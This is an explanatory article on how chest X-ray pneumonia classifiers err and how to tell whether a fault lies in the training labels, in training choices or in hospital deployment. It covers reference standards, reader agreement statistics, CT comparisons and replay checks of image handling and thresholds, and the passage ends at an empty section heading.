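# Explaining the errors of chest X-ray pneumonia classifiers and finding the stage at which they arise

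## What a pneumonia classifier does and where its errors can enter

A pneumonia classifier is a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and gives a score for pneumonia, and usually for a dozen or so other findings. Interest in these classifiers comes partly from a shortage of radiologists. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports that Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015. When a classifier misclassifies a patient's X-ray, the cause may lie in the X-rays and labels that its developers collected, in how they trained the network, or in how a hospital runs it. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what a chest X-ray shows and what happens to it between the X-ray machine and the doctor's screen.

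### What a chest radiograph shows

Pneumonia is a lung infection in which the air sacs (alveoli) fill with pus or fluid. X-rays pass through air more easily than through fluid, so a healthy lung looks dark on a radiograph and an infected region looks whiter. Computed tomography (CT) detects pneumonia more reliably but exposes the patient to more radiation. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* (Siddiqi and Javaid, 2024) gives the dose as 7 millisieverts for a chest CT and 0.1 for a radiograph. Radiographs are also cheaper and easier to get, and they remain the usual test.

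Frontal films are either posteroanterior (PA) or anteroposterior (AP). For a PA view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. For an AP view, the beam enters through the front, often because the patient is in bed and is X-rayed with a portable machine. The heart is then farther from the detector and looks larger, and the image is poorer if the patient cannot sit up or breathe in deeply. About a third of the images that Johnson and colleagues collected from a Boston hospital were portable AP films. Clinicians order portable films for people too sick to travel to the X-ray room, so the view gives some indication of how ill the patient is, regardless of how the lungs look.

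### Pneumonia is a diagnosis, and an opacity is something on a film

Radiologists use different words for what they see and what they conclude. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024), the glossary of a society of chest imaging specialists, defines an opacity as any nonspecific area of increased attenuation, where the body stops more of the beam and the film looks whiter. Consolidation is a narrower term for the even whitening seen when fluid or other material has replaced the air in the alveoli. Neither word names a cause, whereas "pneumonia" typically means infection of the lung tissue. The glossary calls "infiltrate", an old near-synonym for opacity, obsolete and advises against it, but clinicians still use it. NEJM Clinician's *Community-Acquired Pneumonia* bases the diagnosis on signs and symptoms plus "new infiltrates on imaging", and the word still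 appears in radiology reports and therefore in the labels that software extracts from them.

A chest X-ray supplies only part of a pneumonia diagnosis. The American Thoracic Society's current guideline, as summarised by Guideline Central (2025), requires both symptoms and objective findings of inflammation in the alveoli, most often from a chest X-ray. Bleeding into the lung can produce the same consolidation as an infection, and so can organizing pneumonia, a repair process that need not involve infection despite its name. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats consolidation and infiltration as imaging findings, and pneumonia as a disease that needs clinical information and laboratory values to diagnose.

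A network that receives only pixels has none of that information. At best, its score measures how closely a film resembles films that someone labelled "pneumonia". Developers know this, and in *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) kept pneumonia, "despite being a clinical diagnosis", as a label for images that suggested infection.

Labels that radiologists assign from the image do not remove the gap either. In *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), radiologists marked findings such as consolidation with boxes and recorded diagnoses such as pneumonia for the whole film, all without clinical information. The 3,000 test films include 246 with pneumonia, but only 96 with consolidation, 58 with infiltration and 84 with lung opacity. Those three counts add up to 238, so at least eight films carry the diagnosis without any of the three findings that would most obviously support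 it. Before calling a classifier's output wrong, an investigator has to settle whether it was meant to indicate a finding on the image or the disease itself. If the consolidation on a film comes from bleeding, flagging that film is correct only under the first meaning.

Five public collections recur in research on these classifiers:

- ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal films of 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, with labels for 14 findings that software mined from the radiology reports.
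- CheXpert holds 224,316 films of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with 14 labels that software extracted from the reports as positive, negative or uncertain.
- MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, together with the text of the reports.
- VinDr-CXR holds 18,000 PA films from two hospitals in Hanoi, with labels and boxes from 17 radiologists.
- The RSNA pneumonia set, named after the Radiological Society of North America, holds 30,000 of the NIH films, on which 18 radiologists marked opacities that might be pneumonia.

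They differ most importantly in where their labels come from. Software extracts report-derived labels from radiologists' written reports. Radiologists assign image-derived labels by examining the X-rays for that purpose, and even then they often disagree with each other.

### From the X-ray machine to the clinician

The X-ray machine produces an image and often writes text into it, such as a letter for the patient's left or right side, the time, or the word "PORTABLE". Johnson and colleagues note that this text replaces the pixels beneath it before the image reaches the archive, so nobody can recover the original. The image travels as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which combines the pixels with a header describing the patient, the view and how to display the brightness values. Headers can contain errors, such as the incorrect orientation information for some films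 in the Boston collection.

Software must then convert the file into a format the network can process. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on films from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. For the Hanoi films, their code decoded the DICOM file, applied the brightness corrections specified in the header, and inverted any MONOCHROME1 image, in which low values mean white instead of black. It then rescaled the result to 256 grey levels and shrank it to 320 × 320 pixels. The median Hanoi test film measures 2,748 × 2,394 pixels, so the network receives about one pixel for every 64 in the original, and a faint opacity may be lost.

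One of the two networks, DenseNet-121, is convolutional. It slides small filters across the image, and each layer combines the outputs of the layers before it, so early layers detect edges and later ones detect larger patterns. For a 320-pixel film, the last layers produce a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. The network averages each of the 1,024 numbers over the grid, then computes a weighted sum of these averages for each finding, called the logit *z*. The other network, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer. It cuts the film into 400 square patches and repeatedly mixes information among them, so distant parts of the chest can influence each other from the first layer on. It also outputs one logit per finding.

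A logit can take any value. The sigmoid function squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a *p* of 0.5, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. The value *p* need not equal the patient's chance of having pneumonia, even though people call it a probability. Because pneumonia is rare in ChestX-ray14, Chapagai and colleagues weighted each positive film eight times as heavily as a negative one during training. A network that fitted such a weighted target perfectly would output 8*q* / (8*q* + 1 − *q*) for a film whose true chance of pneumonia is *q*, so a true chance of 5% would give an output of about 0.30.

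The system flags a finding as present when its score is above a threshold, also called the operating point. Chapagai and colleagues chose a threshold for each finding on a separate set of NIH films. Other designs add further rules at this stage. For example, the models of Irvin and colleagues took the highest probability across all the views in a study, so a single odd view could determine the output.

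The clinician is often an emergency or intensive care doctor who reads the film before a radiologist does. They may see the flag, the score, or a saliency map, which is a heatmap of the image regions credited with raising or lowering the score. A radiologist in routine care knows the reason for the examination, has earlier films and can adjust the contrast, while the network in the pipeline above has only one small image at a fixed contrast.

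### Counting the errors

A hypothetical hospital runs 1,000 chest X-rays through a classifier. Of the patients, 100 have pneumonia according to the reference standard, which is the source of truth for judging the classifier's outputs.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of pneumonia cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 0.90. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, 890 of 1,000, or 89%. This is lower than the 90% that a program would reach by never flagging anyone.

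A doctor looking at a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right. In this invented example it is 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the flags are wrong even though specificity is high, because there are nine times as many people without pneumonia as with it. The value depends on the share of patients who have the disease, so it can change when the same classifier is used at another clinic. Real systems can have lower or higher values than this one. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, 36% of the DenseNet-121 flags across all findings agreed with the labels at the NIH, 43% in Hanoi and 53% at Stanford.

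Each of these numbers depends on the threshold. Lowering it catches some of the 20 missed patients but adds false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. DenseNet-121 reached 0.785 for pneumonia on the NIH test films, compared with an average of 0.847 over all 14 findings. Pneumonia is among the harder findings to rank, which can't be seen from the average alone.

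### Why good scores do not make a network easy to audit

A pneumonia classifier's score for an image comes from the combined effect of all its weights, roughly seven million in DenseNet-121 and about 86 million in ViT-B/16. No single weight stands for "white patch in the lower right lung", so an auditor can't read the weights to see what produced a score, as they could with the items on a checklist.

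The combination can give a right answer for a bad reason. In the blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, John Zech describes a network that gave one film a 5% probability of pneumonia, which was high for a dataset with a baseline of 1.2%. Zech's heatmap showed that parts of the suspicious area, in the lower right lung, lowered the score, while the bottom edge of the image raised it most. If the heatmap is right, the network ranked the patient correctly without using signs of the disease, and the case still counts as a success in every summary statistic.

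A classifier can achieve a respectable AUROC from the X-ray view alone. *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* reports that 5,492 of the 7,106 films with a suspicious opacity in the RSNA pneumonia set were AP, compared with 1,795 of the 9,790 normal films. Labeling every AP film abnormal and every PA film normal would separate those two groups with an AUROC of about 0.79.

Averages can also hide poor performance on a slice, which is a set of cases that share a property and on which the classifier may do worse than average. Suppose that 25 of the 100 pneumonia patients in the invented hospital had portable films, and that all 20 misses were among them. Sensitivity would be 0.20 for the portable group and 1.00 for the other 75 patients, but still 0.80 overall. To find that the classifier does badly on a slice, someone has to think of counting its cases separately.

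A single wrong score is not enough to identify the stage at which the error arose. Suppose the classifier gives 0.62 to a bedside film of a patient whose lungs hold fluid from heart failure, and flags pneumonia. The training labels may have confused the two conditions, the network may have relied on the word "PORTABLE" in the image, the weighting during training may have inflated the score, or the threshold may have come from a hospital with different patients.

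### Three stages where a fault can enter

It helps to sort the candidates by stage, the part of the system's life where the fault entered.

The training data stage covers the films and their labels, and a typical fault is a label that does not match the patient. In *ChestX-ray8*, the forerunner of ChestX-ray14, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) checked their text-mining software against hand-annotated reports. Of the reports that the software labelled as pneumonia, 66% were labelled correctly. This figure is rough because the check included only 40 reports with pneumonia, but a network trained on such labels learns from many wrong examples.

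Training covers the decisions developers make once they have the data, including the type of network, the image size, the weighting, when to stop, and how to treat uncertain labels. In CheXpert's training set, the software labeled 4,576 studies positive for pneumonia and 15,658 uncertain. A developer who counts every uncertain study as positive gets 20,234 "pneumonia" cases, 77% of which are studies that a radiologist hedged about. The resulting classifier may flag whatever makes radiologists hedge. That error would arise in training, because it comes from how the developer used the labels.

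Deployment covers everything after the weights are final, including the hospital's image handling, its patients and the threshold. If the hospital's software skips the inversion step for MONOCHROME1 files, the network receives a photographic negative in which air is white, and this can cause errors even if the data and training were sound.

An error often appears at a different stage from the one where it arose. Zech and collaborators trained a network on pooled films from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The network learned to detect which system a film came from and used that as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The shortcut improved performance on new films from the same two systems, so ordinary testing would make the network look better, but the gain did not carry over to a new hospital system.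 Staff there would see what looked like a deployment problem, though the error came from the training data.

A badly placed threshold can also make it look as if a network can't recognise a finding at a new hospital. When Chapagai and colleagues moved DenseNet-121 from NIH films to Stanford films, its sensitivity for edema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which means it detected one of the 121 films with edema. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83, so it usually scored films with edema above films without it, but nearly all the scores fell below a threshold tuned on NIH data. A new threshold might be enough to fix this, and would take less work than retraining.

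Faulty labels can make a classifier's correct predictions count as errors. Over ten findings that the two label sets share, the same network had an average AUROC of 0.829 on NIH films and 0.893 on films from Hanoi, although it had never trained on Vietnamese films. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain the difference, since five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi test label, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports. Differences in patients and views may also contribute. They suggest that some of the false alarms on NIH films were probably real findings that the labels had missed.

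## Confirming that the classifier was wrong

An investigation usually starts when somebody notices that the classifier's output disagrees with another source. For example, the classifier flags pneumonia but the radiologist calls the lungs clear, or a patient who was not flagged returns two days later with a fever. That other source may be wrong, so the investigator must first confirm that the classifier made an error before looking for a cause. The answer may depend on whether the output is judged against the finding on the film or the disease itself.

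### What the original report can settle

The radiologist's report is the easiest reference to get because it already exists. It shows what the hospital believed at the time, but it may omit findings that are visible on the film. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared the labels supplied with MIMIC-CXR for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, with experts' readings of the images. Agreement was close to zero, mostly because the reports did not mention the heart. Pneumonia labels may be wrong for the same reason if an investigator counts a report that does not mention pneumonia as "no pneumonia".

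Radiologists also make mistakes when diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia* compared radiologists' readings of 121 X-rays with an audit in which three physicians checked emergency patients' records against preset criteria. The readings had a sensitivity of 69.0% and a specificity of 77.8%, so they missed about three in ten patients who met the criteria.

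### How far reports and images disagree

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured how much it matters whether labels come from the report or the image. They used 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, each a frontal film with its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled every film negative, uncertain or positive for each finding, without seeing the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the films. The team also had 735 MIMIC-CXR films labelled in a similar way, but without the senior radiologist. For those films, they counted a finding as positive on the image if either reader did.

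They expressed agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of films on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each reader called the same number of films positive but chose them at random. Suppose two readers each call 20 of 100 films positive and agree on ten of those positives and on 70 negatives. Then *p*ₒ is 0.80 and *p*ₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fytas and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between negative and positive counts four times as much as one between neighbouring labels.

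Kappa can be low even when readers rarely disagree. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards* (Ominde, Sande and colleagues, 2018), two readers graded the quality of 2,716 children's chest X-rays in Kenya. They agreed on 96% of the grades, yet kappa was 0.15. Nearly all the X-rays were adequate, so chance would have produced almost as much agreement.

In the Cambridge set, 148 reports were positive for consolidation, but 93 of those films (63%) were not positive on the image reading. (The paper's appendix lists 154 positive reports; the other six may be films with an uncertain image label.) Kappa between the reports and the image readings was about 0.22. Unclear wording in the reports can't be the main reason for this disagreement, because the two consultants agreed almost perfectly on what the reports meant, with a kappa of 0.94. Their agreement on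 the films was lower, at 0.47, but still well above 0.22.

The senior radiologist attributed the disagreement to missing context. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever and a cough may write "consolidation" when someone who sees only the film would choose the broader term "lung opacity". The disagreement was in the opposite direction for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where 123 of 165 positive films had no positive report. Pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, is easier to recognise without a history, and its kappa was about 0.55.

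Agreement on consolidation was even lower for the Boston films. It was 0.08 between the merged image labels and the findings section of the report, and 0.06 between those labels and the impression, where the radiologist sums up. Agreement between the two sections of the same report was only 0.45, so an investigator who records that a report was positive also needs to record which section was. All the annotators worked at one institution, and radiologists elsewhere might draw the line between opacity and consolidation differently.

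The choice of reference also changed which classifier looked best. Of the 34 model versions tested on the Cambridge films, the one that ranked first for consolidation against the image labels came 13th against the report labels, with its AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.77. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first against the report labels came ninth against the image labels. The rankings as a whole changed less, with a rank correlation for consolidation of 0.88 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Many of the leading models also had overlapping confidence intervals. The change in first place still matters because a hospital buys the top-ranked model.

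### What image readers do with the word "pneumonia"

None of these results is about pneumonia itself. Fytas and colleagues kept only findings with at least 50 positive cases for their main analysis, and pneumonia was too rare. The counts in their appendix are still informative:

| Films | Source of the label | Positive | Uncertain | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 650 | Image reader 1 | 0 | 0 | 650 |
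| | Image reader 2 | 10 | 65 | 575 |
| | After the senior radiologist's review | 9 | 31 | 610 |
| Boston, 735 | Image reader 1 | 5 | 84 | 646 |
| | Image reader 2 | 0 | 33 | 702 |
| | Report, findings section | 36 | 48 | 70 |
| | Report, impression section | 54 | 81 | 54 |

(The report rows do not add up to 735 because many reports did not mention pneumonia.)

One reader of the Boston films chose "uncertain" for pneumonia 84 times and "positive" five times, and the other never chose "positive". One Cambridge reader marked consolidation on 110 films but never used the pneumonia label. This reader seems to have followed a rule about what a film can show rather than made 650 separate judgements. Specialists who see only the image, as the network does, seldom say definitely that a film shows pneumonia. If an investigator forces them to answer yes or no, the result will depend heavily on which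 answer they give when they are uncertain.

A panel that reads only the image can therefore settle whether an opacity is visible and roughly where it is, but not whether infection caused it. Fytas and colleagues treat image labels as a test of what the film shows and report labels as a test of agreement with a clinical interpretation. They recommend neither source in general.

### What CT adds

CT can check a finding without relying on another reading of the same X-ray, and it often contradicts the X-ray. *High Discordance of Chest X-ray and CT for Detection of Pulmonary Opacities* (Self, Courtney and colleagues, 2012) compared the two in emergency patients. According to the summary in *Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index*, the study included 3,423 patients, and X-rays had a sensitivity of only 44% and a specificity of 93% for opacities seen on CT. *Diagnostic accuracy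 of C-reactive protein and procalcitonin in suspected community-acquired pneumonia adults* examined 200 patients with suspected pneumonia. CT ruled out pneumonia in 16.5% of those whose X-ray showed an infiltrate and revealed an infiltrate in 27% of those whose X-ray did not.

If CT shows a small consolidation that left no trace on the X-ray, counting the classifier's miss as an error holds it to a standard that no reader of the film could meet. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, which covered 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria. Radiologists used CT to establish whether an abnormality existed, then decided whether a reader could reasonably have seen it on the paired X-ray. Only visible abnormalities counted as positive. Deciding what was visible is still a judgement, and the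 team did not measure how well readers agreed on it. They warn that some of the apparent errors may come from the reference standard.

The time between the X-ray and the CT also matters, because consolidation can appear or clear within days. Basar and colleagues allowed at most two days for such findings. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed four hours, but they relied on routine CT reports and counted findings described as "possible" or "suspicious" as positive, so a classifier that does not flag a doubtful opacity is counted as having missed it. Both teams tested the same product, hChestXR, at the manufacturer's threshold. Its specificity was 82% for "consolidation/opacity" in the first study and 94.6% for "consolidation/infiltration" in the second. The patients, X-ray views and definitions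 all differed, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference in specificity comes from the CT reference.

The main drawback of CT for a single disputed case is that the patient may not have had one. Doctors order CT for selected patients, often the sicker or more puzzling ones. The French *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* considers even low-dose CT impractical as a routine test for suspected pneumonia because access is limited. Like an X-ray, CT shows consolidation but doesn't identify its cause.

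### Diagnoses that use the whole record

The broadest reference standard combines images, laboratory results and patient outcomes. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024) show how much difference it can make. They developed a network on 700,555 frontal films from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, labelled from radiologists' routine readings. Its AUROC was 0.985 on held-out films from the same collections. They then tested it on 430 patients with suspected pneumonia in Geneva and Paris, for whom expert panels had reached a diagnosis from all the available data. The AUROC was about 0.74 in both groups.

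The Geneva panel consisted of eleven senior physicians and a number of chest radiologists, according to *Role of Clinical Characteristics and Biomarkers at Admission to Predict One-Year Mortality*. They knew each patient's outcome and rated the probability of pneumonia as low, intermediate or high. They reviewed cases on which they disagreed by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their ratings over several rounds until the ratings converge.

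The fall from 0.985 to 0.74 reflects more than the change of reference. Every patient in the second test had symptoms that suggested pneumonia, and about 60% of the films came from bedridden patients. The paper also describes splitting the original collections by film rather than by patient, so the training set may have included other films of the test patients, which would inflate the 0.985. Experienced chest radiologists who read the same X-rays scored between 0.72 and 0.78 against the panels, so much of the network's apparent failure seems to come from the limits of what an X-ray can show.

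CT was more accurate, at 79.0% in Geneva and 89.6% in Paris, but it did not always match the panels either. The comparison somewhat favours both CT and X-ray, because the panels had seen the images from both. Hofmeister and colleagues call this incorporation bias, which occurs when the test being evaluated is also part of the reference.

Some diagnoses remain uncertain even with all this information. In the 200-patient study of C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, a committee that had CT scans and 28 days of follow-up still classed 23 patients as "possible" and eight as "probable" pneumonia. Whether "possible" cases count as pneumonia can change a study's result. Hofmeister and colleagues first counted the "possible" cases in Paris as not having pneumonia, and found no significant difference between the network and the radiologist. When they counted those cases as pneumonia, the radiologist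 did significantly worse than the network.

Stricter criteria for labelling films can remove the doubtful cases, but they may also remove the disputed one. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* counted a film as positive only if the radiologist had diagnosed pneumonia, the patient received antibiotics, and both the patient and the later images improved. A negative film needed a negative reading, a clear CT within a day and no antibiotics. A patient whose pneumonia the radiologist missed meets neither set of criteria, but may be the one an investigator needs to classify.

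### How a noisy reference creates and hides errors

The invented hospital from the previous section had 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had pneumonia. Its classifier made 110 errors: 20 misses and 90 false alarms. Suppose an investigator who doesn't know which patients had pneumonia judges the classifier by radiology reports. The reports miss 20% of the pneumonia patients and wrongly list pneumonia for 10% of the others, and these errors are independent of the classifier's. Both error rates are lower than those in the audit of 121 X-rays.

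| Truth and output | Report positive | Report negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 64 | 16 |
| Pneumonia, not flagged | 16 | 4 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 9 | 81 |
| No pneumonia, not flagged | 81 | 729 |

The investigator counts 194 errors: 97 flagged patients with a negative report and 97 unflagged patients with a positive one. In half of these cases, the classifier was right and the report was wrong. The investigator also misses 13 real errors because the reports contain the same mistakes. Measured against the reports, the classifier's sensitivity is 73 of 170, or 43%, but its true sensitivity is 80%.

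At this hospital, an apparent false alarm is much more likely to be a real error than an apparent miss is. Of the 97 apparent false alarms, 81 are real, compared with only 16 of the 97 apparent misses. Patients without pneumonia are so numerous that even a small rate of wrongly positive reports creates more apparent misses than there are real ones. An investigator who picked an apparent miss at random and looked for its cause would probably be trying to explain a correct output.

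A noisy reference can also make a classifier look better than it is. Networks that learn from reports can learn the reports' mistakes, so both may make the same errors. If the reports missed the same 20 patients as the classifier and were otherwise right, the classifier's sensitivity would appear to be 80 of 80.

### Settling one disputed case

For a single patient, the investigator can afford more care than a study of thousands. A workable procedure has five steps:

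1. Write down two questions before anyone looks at the case. Was an opacity visible on this film? Did the patient have pneumonia at the time?
2. Ask at least three radiologists to read the original film at full resolution, separately, without the score, the saliency map, the report or the outcome. Mix it with other films so that nobody can tell which one is in dispute. Each reader marks the finding as negative, uncertain or positive, and gives its location.
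3. Let the readers discuss any disagreement without knowing each other's identity, and keep their first answers on file.
4. Record "indeterminate" if they still disagree, or if they agree that the film can't answer the question.
5. Only then open the clinical record. Physicians who took no part in the reading answer the second question from CT, laboratory results, cultures and the course of the illness, and they may also answer "indeterminate".

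The discussion step follows *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), in which radiologists exchanged anonymous comments through a website. Two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements. In one panel, the readers disagreed about whether 51 films showed airspace opacity or edema, a common problem when a patient may have pneumonia, heart failure or both. After discussion, the panel settled on opacity for 20 films, edema for 11, both for 15 and neither for 5.

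Evidence from after the X-ray can also be misleading. A patient who was well on the day of the X-ray can develop pneumonia afterwards. Recovery after antibiotics is weak evidence of infection if the patient was also treated for heart failure. And if the doctor prescribed the antibiotics because the classifier flagged the X-ray, the prescription isn't independent evidence that the classifier was right. Firmer evidence may be available for critically ill patients. *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results* used fluid washed from the lungs and a review of the records by two physicians.

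The two answers together determine what the investigator should call the output:

| Opacity visible? | Pneumonia? | Classifier flagged | Classifier did not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct | Miss |
| Yes | No | Right about the finding, wrong about the disease | Wrong about the finding, right about the disease |
| No | Yes | Right about the disease, for unknown reasons | Miss that a reader of the film might not have avoided |
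| No | No | False alarm | Correct |

If either answer is indeterminate, the investigator can judge only the other question. A flag in the third row may deserve attention even though it was right, because the network could have relied on a shortcut.

### The objection that a consensus is only an opinion

A defender of the classifier could object that a panel's verdict is still opinion, from three readers instead of one. The objection has some merit, because a panel can agree after discussion simply because one reader was persuasive. Duggan and colleagues' two panels discussed the same film, which showed a possible pneumothorax (air around the lung), and reached opposite conclusions.

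Some expert opinions are more reproducible than others, though. Duggan and colleagues gave about 1,100 films to two independent panels of three radiologists and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. For airspace opacity, agreement was 0.44 between single readers from the two panels and 0.62 between the panels' majority votes. Discussion did not improve agreement on airspace opacity (0.61), but it raised agreement on edema from 0.30 to 0.44. For airspace opacity, then, most of the benefit comes from having three independent readers, and an investigator loses little by omitting the discussion.

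Reproducible answers can still be wrong. In the Kenyan study, a panel of senior radiologists rechecked 205 films that both first readers had judged free of pneumonia under the World Health Organization's X-ray criteria, and found pneumonia in 13. The panel confirmed all 27 films that both readers had called positive. Two readers who agree that a film is clear may have overlooked the same faint patch.

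The weight of the objection depends on whether the question is about the film or the disease. There is no better authority on whether an opacity is visible on a film than trained people looking carefully. But a panel that has seen only the film can be unanimous about whether the patient had pneumonia and still be wrong. A CT scan or a culture can show that the panel was wrong about the disease without showing that it misread the film. When no such evidence exists and the readers split two to one, the case is accurately recorded as "disputed". This also keeps it out of any count of the classifier's errors, including counts of how often clinicians followed a wrong flag.

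## Checking the deployed system: image handling, thresholds and patient population

Once a panel has confirmed that the classifier was wrong, the easiest thing to check is whether the hospital ran it correctly. The investigator does this by replay, running the stored original image through the system again with one component changed. A replay needs one file and a few seconds of computing. Retraining needs the training data, which the hospital usually doesn't have, and it won't help if the fault lies in the image handling, because the new network would receive the same damaged images. If the image still gets the wrong score when every component works as intended, the investigator can rule out image handling and turn to the training data and training choices.

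### Replaying one film

The investigator first replays the case without changing any component, running the original DICOM file from the archive through the version of the system that the hospital used that day, and compares the new score with the logged one. If the scores match, any later change must come from the component that the investigator swaps. If they differ, somebody may have updated the software or a setting, or the system may have processed a different file, and the investigator has to find out which before continuing.

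In the next replays, the investigator replaces the hospital's components, one at a time, with the developers' own, such as the code that prepared their test films. The order matters because checking a film's contrast is useless if the film belongs to another patient. If no single replacement corrects the score but all of them together do, there are probably two faults, and the investigator has to replace components in pairs.

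| Check | Typical fault | Effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The system attaches a result to the wrong person | Correct for somebody else's film | Name, date or anatomy does not match earlier films |
| View and body part | The system treats a side-on chest film or an abdominal film as a frontal chest film | Unpredictable, because the network never trained on such images | Obvious to anyone who opens the image |
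| Greyscale | Software skips the inversion of a MONOCHROME1 file | Unpredictable, and likely to affect every such file | Air is white and bone is black in the network's input |
| Windowing | The brightness range is too narrow or too wide | Faint opacities vanish, or normal lung looks white | Pixel values pile up at black or white, or crowd into a few greys |
| Cropping | Software cuts off the lung bases or leaves wide borders | The network misses an opacity outside the crop, or sees small lungs | The input covers a different area from the original |
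| Resizing | Software pads films to a square, but the developers stretched theirs | Often a small change, which matters near the threshold | The chest has different proportions from the training films |
| Model version | The hospital runs old weights or a different software library | Anything from a tiny change to a large one | The logged version differs from the approved one |
| Threshold | The threshold belongs to another version or hospital | None, but the flag changes | The flag is wrong under the documented threshold |
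| Display | The screen shows an old result or another finding | None | The log and the screen disagree |

Clinicians cannot see some of these faults. Radiologists' viewing software corrects the greyscale, so a MONOCHROME1 film can look normal to every clinician and still reach the network with its greyscale inverted. The investigator should therefore save and view the exact pixels that enter the network. The effect of an inversion or a bad crop on a pneumonia score depends on the network and the film, and the investigator can measure it only with the replay.

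The file header is an unreliable guide to a chest film's view. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, a free set of programs that check and standardise chest films, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. The header field that describes the series named a view for only 12,580 of 22,274 films, and anyone relying on it would have mistaken 364 side-on films for frontal ones.

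DICOM files can also carry look-up tables, which convert the stored values into the intended brightness. When Selby and colleagues applied these tables, films from different manufacturers differed less in contrast. A pipeline that skips the tables therefore gives the classifier images with contrast differences that are due more to the make of the machine than to the patient.

Rescaling can also lose detail. Suppose the chest occupies pixel values from 0 to 1,000, and a metal marker reaches 4,000. If the software maps the whole range evenly to 256 grey levels, the chest gets only 64 of them, and a faint opacity may no longer differ from the lung around it. Wide borders also reduce detail. If they take up a fifth of the width on each side, an input 320 pixels wide has only 192 left for the chest.

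A different version of a software library can change decisions even when the weights stay the same. Chapagai and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 under one version of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and analysed it under another that rounded some intermediate values differently. This changed 553 of 305,676 decisions on NIH films, or 0.18%, and the largest change in a probability was 0.19. Only seven decisions changed for DenseNet-121. The AUROC for each finding stayed the same to three decimals, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC after such an update would have missed these changes. The update could still have changed the decision on a disputed film that scored close to the threshold.

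### What automated quality control catches

People still do most of this checking by eye. According to *Towards Automated Quality Assurance*, technologists and radiologists typically discover a rotated patient, a clipped field or a poor exposure only after taking the X-ray. AutoQC automates part of the work in four stages. Each stage prepares the image for the next and can mark it for review or exclusion.

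The tool removed all the printed text from 88.5% of films from outside the development data, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In 0.47% of films, it treated jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lung, which could erase an opacity. It cropped 57.2% of films, and Selby and colleagues found no case in which it cropped out anything that should have been kept. Its quality score had a specificity of 96.7% but identified only 34.0% of poor films, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. When films with those defects were excluded, it identified all the blurred, low-contrast and badly framed ones.

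A film that passes AutoQC may therefore still be faulty. The tool is meant for developers cleaning up large collections, and it took about 17 seconds per film on 100 processors and a graphics card. Its makers tested how removing text affects a network that identifies the X-ray view, but not one that detects pneumonia. Such a tool is probably most useful to an investigator after a replay has found a fault, when it can search the hospital's other films for the same problem.

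### A threshold can fail while the ranking holds

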